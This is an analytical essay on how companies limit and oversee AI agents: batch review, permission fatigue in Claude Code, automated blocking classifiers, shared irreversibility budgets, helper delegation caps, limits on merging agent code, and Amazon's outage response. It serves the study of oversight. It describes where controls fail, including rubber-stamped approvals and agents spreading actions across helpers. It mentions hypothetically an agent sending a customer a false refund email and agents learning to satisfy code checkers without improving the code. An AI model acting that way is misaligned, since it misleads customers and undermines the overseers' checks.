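Correcting all 2,000 accounts in batches of 50 takes 40 checks, or 200 minutes of a person's time. Batches of 200 would take 50 minutes to check, but one mistake could then affect 200 accounts. Checking ten accounts in a batch of 50 will almost certainly reveal a rule that is wrong for half of them. If only one account is wrong, however, the check has a 20% chance of including it, so the retailer should still keep the old values after approval.

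Such long, restricted runs already exist. *GenericAgent* (2026) describes an overnight session that started after the user had been away for 30 minutes. The agent chose its own tasks, but its policy allowed only inspection, reports, new tools and reversible local maintenance. The policy excluded publishing, payments and destructive changes. The new tools are worth checking in the morning, because an error in one could affect every later run that uses it.

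The retailer can enlarge the batches if the first ones contain no errors. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends this kind of graduated autonomy, and recommends timing human decisions according to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Jarmak would extend an agent's authority separately for each type of action, so a good record of correcting discounts would not justify letting the agent issue refunds.

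### Frequent stops and careless approval

The best evidence that frequent stops lead to careless approval comes from Claude Code. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests. Most of these commands were probably safe, so Anthropic also arranged a test with 1,053 paid testers. Each saw one request for a clearly dangerous command among the ordinary ones, and only 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the dangerous request came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

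The testers weren't working on their own projects and may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also has an interest in the result because it sells the alternative. But neither point easily explains why the testers caught fewer dangerous commands as the session went on.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds similar problems outside the laboratory. In 80 of the 290 reports it examined, users had let the agent act without asking for permission. In 31, the agent's request for permission didn't make the consequences clear. For example, a command to run a setup script looks routine, but the script may contain any commands.

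In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default in Claude Code for individual and team plans, replacing approval of each action. An automated check blocks actions it classifies as destructive, irreversible or directed outside the user's environment. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the test. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. The check looks for dangerous actions, so it probably wouldn't detect a program that adds Canadian dollars as if they were US dollars.

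People may pay more attention to larger decisions. Users rejected 39% of Claude Code's plans, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. Some rejections will reflect taste, but people don't approve every plan automatically. A ten-step limit would interrupt a 1,000-step task about 100 times, and people would probably stop reading the requests. Reviewing the plan and then the finished branch would need their attention only twice.

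### One decision that holds up other work

Waiting for approval can also delay unrelated work. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) tested this with one money transfer that needed approval, one that competed for the same funds and 16 unrelated transfers.

Suppose an account holds $1,000 and an $800 transfer is waiting for approval. The software could stop all transfers until a person decides, but this would delay 16 unrelated ones. It could instead let other transfers continue and check the balance again after the decision. If a competing transfer has taken $500 by then, the $800 transfer can no longer go through, even if approved. In the test, every pending approval became invalid this way.

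A better solution is to reserve the $800. The software rejects the competing transfer and lets the unrelated ones continue. This works for money, stock or anything else that a company can set aside. It's harder when the pending decision is about something like a new design, which many later tasks may depend on.

An agent can also work on something else while it waits. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) saves the exact action that needs approval, lets the agent continue with other tasks and resumes the action once someone approves it. This largely answers the objection, as long as the other tasks don't assume that approval will come. For example, an agent waiting for approval of a refund might email the customer that the money is on its way, which would be false if the refund were rejected.

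### Small actions that add up

Limits on individual actions can fail when many agents act at once. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) simulates a company with 50 purchasing agents. Each can place orders of up to $50,000, and the company will accept at most $250,000 in total unrecoverable losses. When a supplier's prices jump, many agents decide to buy at the same time. Every order stayed within its own limit, but the company's losses exceeded $250,000 in all 300 simulated runs and averaged 2.4 times that amount. The individual limits were enough with ten agents, but with 1,000 agents losses reached 48 times the acceptable amount.

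Mohammadi and Bindschaedler propose a shared budget. Before each order, software estimates a high but plausible loss after any refund or resale, here 52% of the price. It subtracts that amount from the remaining budget, or refuses the order if too little remains. No run with this budget exceeded the acceptable loss. An automatic stop that reacted to losses worked less well, because the orders had already gone through by the time it detected them.

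The budget also has drawbacks. It allowed only 14% of the orders during the price jump, and ordinary orders afterwards had to wait until the budget was renewed. One misbehaving group of agents could also use up the whole budget. When this happened, another group completed only 48% of its work. That share rose to 89% when the misbehaving group had a separate limit within the total.

The estimates of loss are the weakest part. If the same event that triggers the orders also makes refunds harder to get, each estimate is too low. In a simulation of this case, losses exceeded the acceptable amount in 59% of runs even though the budget appeared intact. All these percentages depend on the simulation's invented prices and recovery rates, but whatever the values, individual limits can't control the total unless someone keeps track of it.

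An agent can also spread its actions across helpers. *Bounded Agents* (2026) therefore counts what an agent has already used against the limits of any helper it delegates work to. It proves that a helper's blast radius then can't exceed that of the agent that created it. Reid and colleagues suggest capping the number of helpers and setting time limits that shut them down if they lose contact with the agent in charge.

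*The Controllability Trap* (2026) proposed a simpler budget for military agents. Each action gets a score from 0 (fully reversible) to 1 (irreversible), and once the total reaches a limit, the agent needs a person's permission to continue. The retailer's agent would have used almost none of this budget, because it only edited a branch and opened a pull request. Even 1,000 such pull requests would have used little of it, regardless of how much other work depended on them.

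## Limits on how much agent work is merged

A company can also limit how much of its agents' work enters the shared code. This leaves fewer changes for other people to build on, even when each change looks harmless by itself.

### Slowing, storing or refusing work

Engineers call this kind of limit backpressure. Costa, who writes about software engineering, defines it as a signal from one part of a system that it can't accept more work. The source of the work then has to slow down, store the excess or discard it.

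Zechner wants to slow the agent by limiting the code it generates each day to what the programmer can review. A programmer who reads 400 lines per hour and has two hours a day for review would set the limit at 800 lines. That is 4% of the 20,000 lines an agent can write in a few hours.

Osmani (2026), in *The Orchestration Tax is You*, instead limits the number of agents to what one person can review properly, which for most people is a low single digit. The argument uses Amdahl's law, a formula for how much faster a job gets when several workers share it but part of it can't be shared:

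speedup = 1 / (s + (1 - s) / N)

Here s is the share of the job that only one worker can do, and N is the number of workers. If a quarter of the work is judgement that only the programmer can supply, the job goes twice as fast with three agents, about 3.5 times as fast with 20, and never more than four times as fast, however many agents are added. The formula leaves out the time a person loses when switching between agents, so the real gain from 20 agents would be smaller.

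Osmani reviews several agents' work in one sitting to reduce that switching. This does no harm while the work waits in separate branches, but if the agents merge before review, delaying review to do it in batches gives other people longer to build on the errors.

Ronacher writes that Pi, Zechner's agent framework, automatically closes pull requests except those from trusted contributors. This keeps the review queue short without anyone having to read the rejected changes, but it also turns away good work from newcomers and doesn't limit trusted contributors who use agents.

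Some software sets a fixed cap on how many pull requests an agent can open. LangWatch's agent, Langy, opens at most 20 per project per day, and users can't raise the limit in settings because it is written into the code. A fixed cap is easy to enforce, but it doesn't adjust to how much time reviewers have. If each pull request took half an hour to review, 20 would take ten hours. If the only reviewer went on holiday for two weeks, up to 20 more could still arrive every day.

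Costa would rather have agents check more of the work themselves so that less of it reaches people. That helps with faults an agent can recognise, but someone still has to decide how much of the remaining work to accept.

### A different speed for each part of the code

Richardson (2026), a software architect, argues in *Speed limits, GenAI coding agents and Autobahns* that the safe speed for an agent depends on which part of the codebase it is changing, whereas all the limits above apply to the codebase as a whole. Richardson compares an agent to a car that can do 150 miles per hour but whose owner still drives slowly past a school. A team can likewise choose to use an agent below its top speed.

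A module is a part of a program with its own job, such as calculating tax. Richardson would let agents work quickly on modules that have few connections to others and fast, reliable tests, and on familiar kinds of work, such as code that passes data to an outside service. Richardson would have them work slowly on code at the core of the business, on new kinds of design, and on any module that is closely tied to others or hard to test. One feature may involve several modules, so the agent may have to change speed partway through.

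The growth model shows why this can work better than a single limit. Suppose the retailer merges 19 changes per day, and one reviewer, who can handle 20 per day, reads them afterwards in order of arrival. As in the earlier queue, each change waits a day on average. Fifteen of the 19 changes affect isolated pages, such as a gift guide, where each piece gains 0.02 dependents per day (b = 0.02), or one every 50 days. The other four affect shared code, such as the customer totals, where each piece gains 0.9 per day (b = 0.9).

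The next table compares this with a policy in which the reviewer reads only changes to shared code. Under that policy, errors in the isolated pages are found only through use, at the rate of 0.09 per day suggested by the timing of fixes in open-source projects.

| Code | Average affected set if the reviewer reads all 19 changes | Average affected set if the reviewer reads only shared code |
|---|---|---|
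| Isolated pages | 1.02 | 1.29 |
| Shared code | 10 | 1.06 |

A limit of 19 is too loose for the shared code, where each error affects ten pieces of work before the reviewer finds it. It is also stricter than necessary for the isolated pages, where errors hardly spread even if no one reviews them. If 5% of changes are faulty, one day's errors affect about 2.8 pieces of work under the single limit. With separate limits, that figure would fall to about 2.1 even if the retailer doubled its isolated changes to 30 per day.

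In deciding how fast an agent should go, Richardson considers how much harm a failure could do as well as the number of connections. A gift guide with no dependents could still reveal customers' addresses, and ordinary use might never expose the flaw. The retailer should scan isolated pages for security flaws and have a person review any of those pages that handle private data.

A module's safe speed can also change quickly, as it did when the retailer's totals program gained its first dependents within a day. The limit should therefore depend on a regularly updated count of each module's dependents.

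Richardson offers no measurements, but other programmers sort agents' work in much the same way. Zechner recommends giving agents tasks that don't require them to understand the whole system, whose results they can check themselves, and that nothing critical depends on. Osmani leaves isolated tasks to background agents and works on difficult bugs and design decisions one at a time.

### Meeting a limit without reducing the risk

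A team can obey a limit and still merge as much unchecked work as before. Suppose the retailer allows ten changes per day, and each averages 100 lines. Reading all ten takes 2.5 hours at 400 lines per hour. If agents start putting 500 lines in each change, the team still meets the limit, but reading all ten takes 12.5 hours.

| What the limit counts | How a team can meet it without reducing the risk |
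|---|---|
| Agents running at once | Give each agent more work |
| Changes merged per day | Put more lines in each change |
| Lines merged per day | Leave out tests, or use the allowance for the riskiest code |
| Unreviewed changes outstanding | Approve changes without reading them |

A limit on unreviewed changes is harder to evade with these tricks than the others are, because a team has to complete reviews before it can merge more. It also adjusts to reviewers' availability. If they go on holiday, merging stops once the backlog reaches the limit, whereas a daily cap keeps letting in new work. Counting the backlog in lines prevents a team from hiding a lot of work in a few changes. The retailer might allow 2,000 unreviewed lines in isolated code and 200 in shared code.

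The limit fails if people approve code they haven't read. Osmani warns that tired, overloaded reviewers do this because forming their own opinion of an agent's code takes too much effort. A strict limit may encourage it, since approving a change makes room for the next one. The retailer could have a second person review a few approved changes each week without seeing the first review. If the second reviewer keeps finding errors that the first one missed, the backlog is larger than it looks because some approved changes still need a proper review.

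### What happened when projects adopted Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on how a sudden increase in code affects a project. It studied 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, between January 2024 and March 2025. It estimated when each project started using Cursor from the date of the first Cursor settings file in its history.

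They matched these projects with 1,380 similar ones that showed no sign of using Cursor, then used a method called difference-in-differences to compare monthly changes in both groups until August 2025. If output rose by 40% in the Cursor projects and by 10% in the others over the same months, the researchers would attribute only the difference to Cursor. The method assumes that both groups would have developed similarly without Cursor, and their earlier trends were consistent with that.

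| Measure | Average change after adopting Cursor |
|---|---|
| Commits per month | +2.6%, which chance could explain |
| Lines added per month | +28.6% |
| Warnings from an automatic code checker | +30.3% |
| Code complexity, a measure of how hard the code is to follow | +41.6% |

Projects added three to five times as many lines of code in the first month, but the increase had disappeared after two months, while the extra warnings and complexity remained.

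On average, projects added more lines without making significantly more commits, so each commit grew by roughly a quarter. A cap on the number of commits would not have prevented most of this increase.

The results partly support Zechner. Hao He and colleagues found that projects slowed down after their code became more complex or gathered more warnings. But they estimate that complexity would have had to roughly triple to cancel the whole gain in speed, and it rose far less than that. They suspect that the gain also shrank because many developers became frustrated with Cursor and stopped using it. Some of the gain remained in months when developers were still editing their Cursor settings.

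Merging less agent code would probably reduce the warnings more than the complexity. Most of the extra warnings came with the larger codebase, and projects that grew as much without Cursor would have gained a similar number. Complexity was still about 9% higher in projects using Cursor after adjusting for codebase size and development speed. Merging less of this code would leave each part just as hard to understand, so teams would also need to simplify it.

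Instead of a fixed limit, He and colleagues suggest that a coding tool offer less new code when a project's complexity or number of warnings passes a healthy level. Developers would then have to clean up the code before adding more. This restriction would be hard to get around by making larger changes, but agents might learn to satisfy the automatic checker without making the code clearer.

The agents in this study are now old, and newer results are more mixed. The company that had asked its engineers to double their merged pull requests was still producing far more in April 2026 than in early 2025, so speed doesn't always fall back after two months. He et al. had expected companies to differ from open-source projects, since managers can require people to keep using a tool. Xia and Miller's more recent data show more corrections to agents' code but no clear increase in its total maintenance.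 The newer work gives less reason to expect a slowdown, but errors are still a concern.

### Amazon's response to its outages

Amazon's retail website had several serious failures in early March 2026. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* puts the reported losses at about 120,000 orders on 2 March, when shoppers saw incorrect delivery times, and 6.3 million on 5 March. During the 5 March failure, which lasted about six hours, shoppers couldn't check out, see prices or open their accounts.

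The Financial Times and Amazon disagree about AI's role in the outages. According to the newspaper's *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, wrote that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to approve any AI-assisted change. Amazon says it introduced no new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools. It also says that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and that only one involved an AI tool, when an engineer followed inaccurate advice the tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki.

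*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the Financial Times saw two versions of an internal document about the incidents. The first named AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025, but Amazon removed that reference before the meeting where staff were to discuss the document. The Register's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages* adds that Amazon stood by an earlier statement that it had seen no compelling evidence of more incidents with AI tools. Amazon didn't provide data that would let outsiders check this claim.

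If Amazon's account is right, a limit on merging AI-written code wouldn't have prevented the incident that involved AI, because the engineer acted on bad advice. The company says its systems let the engineer's mistake have a broader impact than it should have. A limit on how much a single mistake can affect would have addressed this more directly.

Amazon's reported response resembled Richardson's idea of slowing down only where a mistake would do the most harm. According to Canadian Occupational Safety, internal documents describe a 90-day reset covering about 335 systems that directly affect shoppers. Engineers changing these systems had to get extra approvals, document their changes and pass automated reliability checks. Treadwell called this "controlled friction". The rules are consistent with Amazon's denial because they cover all changes to these critical systems, whether or not AI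 was involved.

Amazon itself has confirmed a narrower approval rule, which requires review by a colleague for access to live systems. It introduced the rule after a December 2025 outage involving the agent Kiro, in which a tool for tracking cloud costs failed. Amazon blames the outage on misconfigured access permissions rather than AI, and says it received no customer inquiries about the interruption.

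More approvals don't guarantee better decisions. *Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Fails* (Hembree, 2026) reported in June that Amazon's top security engineer thinks having a person approve each AI recommendation is a broken practice, because people aren't consistent. An approval rule for a few hundred critical systems should work better than one for every AI-assisted change, because each reviewer would get fewer requests.

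### Would companies keep a limit voluntarily?

A company has a financial reason to keep a limit if the outages and rework it prevents would cost more than the delays it causes. Suppose a large retailer loses 6.3 million orders in an outage, as Amazon reportedly did. If half of those orders are placed later and each of the rest would have earned the retailer $2, the outage costs it $6.3 million.

Now suppose that a limit on merging would prevent one such outage every quarter but waste some of the time of the retailer's 10,000 engineers, who each cost $1,000 per working day. Wasting 1% of their time over a quarter with 63 working days would also cost $6.3 million, so the retailer would accept the limit only if it wasted less than 1% of their time.

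The retailer's calculation leaves out other people's losses. If the outage also costs independent sellers on its website $6.3 million, a limit that wastes 1.5% of engineers' time would cost the retailer $9.45 million and save $12.6 million in total. The retailer would still reject the limit, because its own share of the savings would be only $6.3 million. Contracts that require it to compensate sellers could change its decision.

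Customers could also put pressure on a company by leaving, but only if they know which companies are careless. They notice outages, but they can't see how much unreviewed code a company has merged. A company that reviews everything may release new features later than a competitor with 2,000 unreviewed changes, and customers may prefer the competitor until something goes wrong.

Even after a failure, customers depend on the company to explain it. *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026) describes a November outage that took down Microsoft's Outlook email service for most of a day. Microsoft traced the outage to a bug in a July update, which had been in use worldwide for over three months, and said AI agents weren't involved. Woodruff believes people wrote, reviewed and tested the software in the usual way. If so, the size of the review backlog wouldn't have warned customers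 about this bug.

Companies also give employees reasons to ignore a limit. In August, Amazon published *I'm an Amazon SVP who hadn't coded in 25 years* (Galetti, 2026), in which its head of human resources describes writing 100,000 lines of code with AI. The programming blog threedots.tech points out that anyone can generate that much in a day, and that the amount means nothing until they know the code works.

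A memo from Amazon's engineering leaders, published in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026), tells engineers that long-term results matter most. It calls counts of code changes and AI use deeply flawed measures that can do harm when managers turn them into targets, but says these counts correlate well with the results Amazon wants. *A finding, not a failing (Amazon)* (Neely, 2026) notes that the memo also recommends watching the tenth percentile of AI adoption to find teams that aren't embracing the tools. An engineer on such a team may hesitate to follow Zechner's advice to generate less code.

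Competition has the same effect. Bishop (2026) reports in *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* that a team in Amazon's cloud division took a new AI model from concept to public release in less than a week. A rival that spent an extra week on review would take more than twice as long.

Some people keep limits voluntarily. Pi's maintainers would have to read the pull requests themselves, so they benefit directly from closing them. Companies have a similar reason to prevent rework, which their own engineers have to do, and to protect systems that bring in revenue, as Amazon's reported reset did. They have less reason to limit changes whose errors mainly harm outsiders, especially if nobody is likely to trace the harm back to the company.

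Large customers could ask a supplier how many lines of unreviewed code are in its live software and how long the oldest have been there. This would give the supplier a reason to keep the backlog small. It would also give reviewers a reason to approve code without reading it, so customers should also ask for the results of second reviews.
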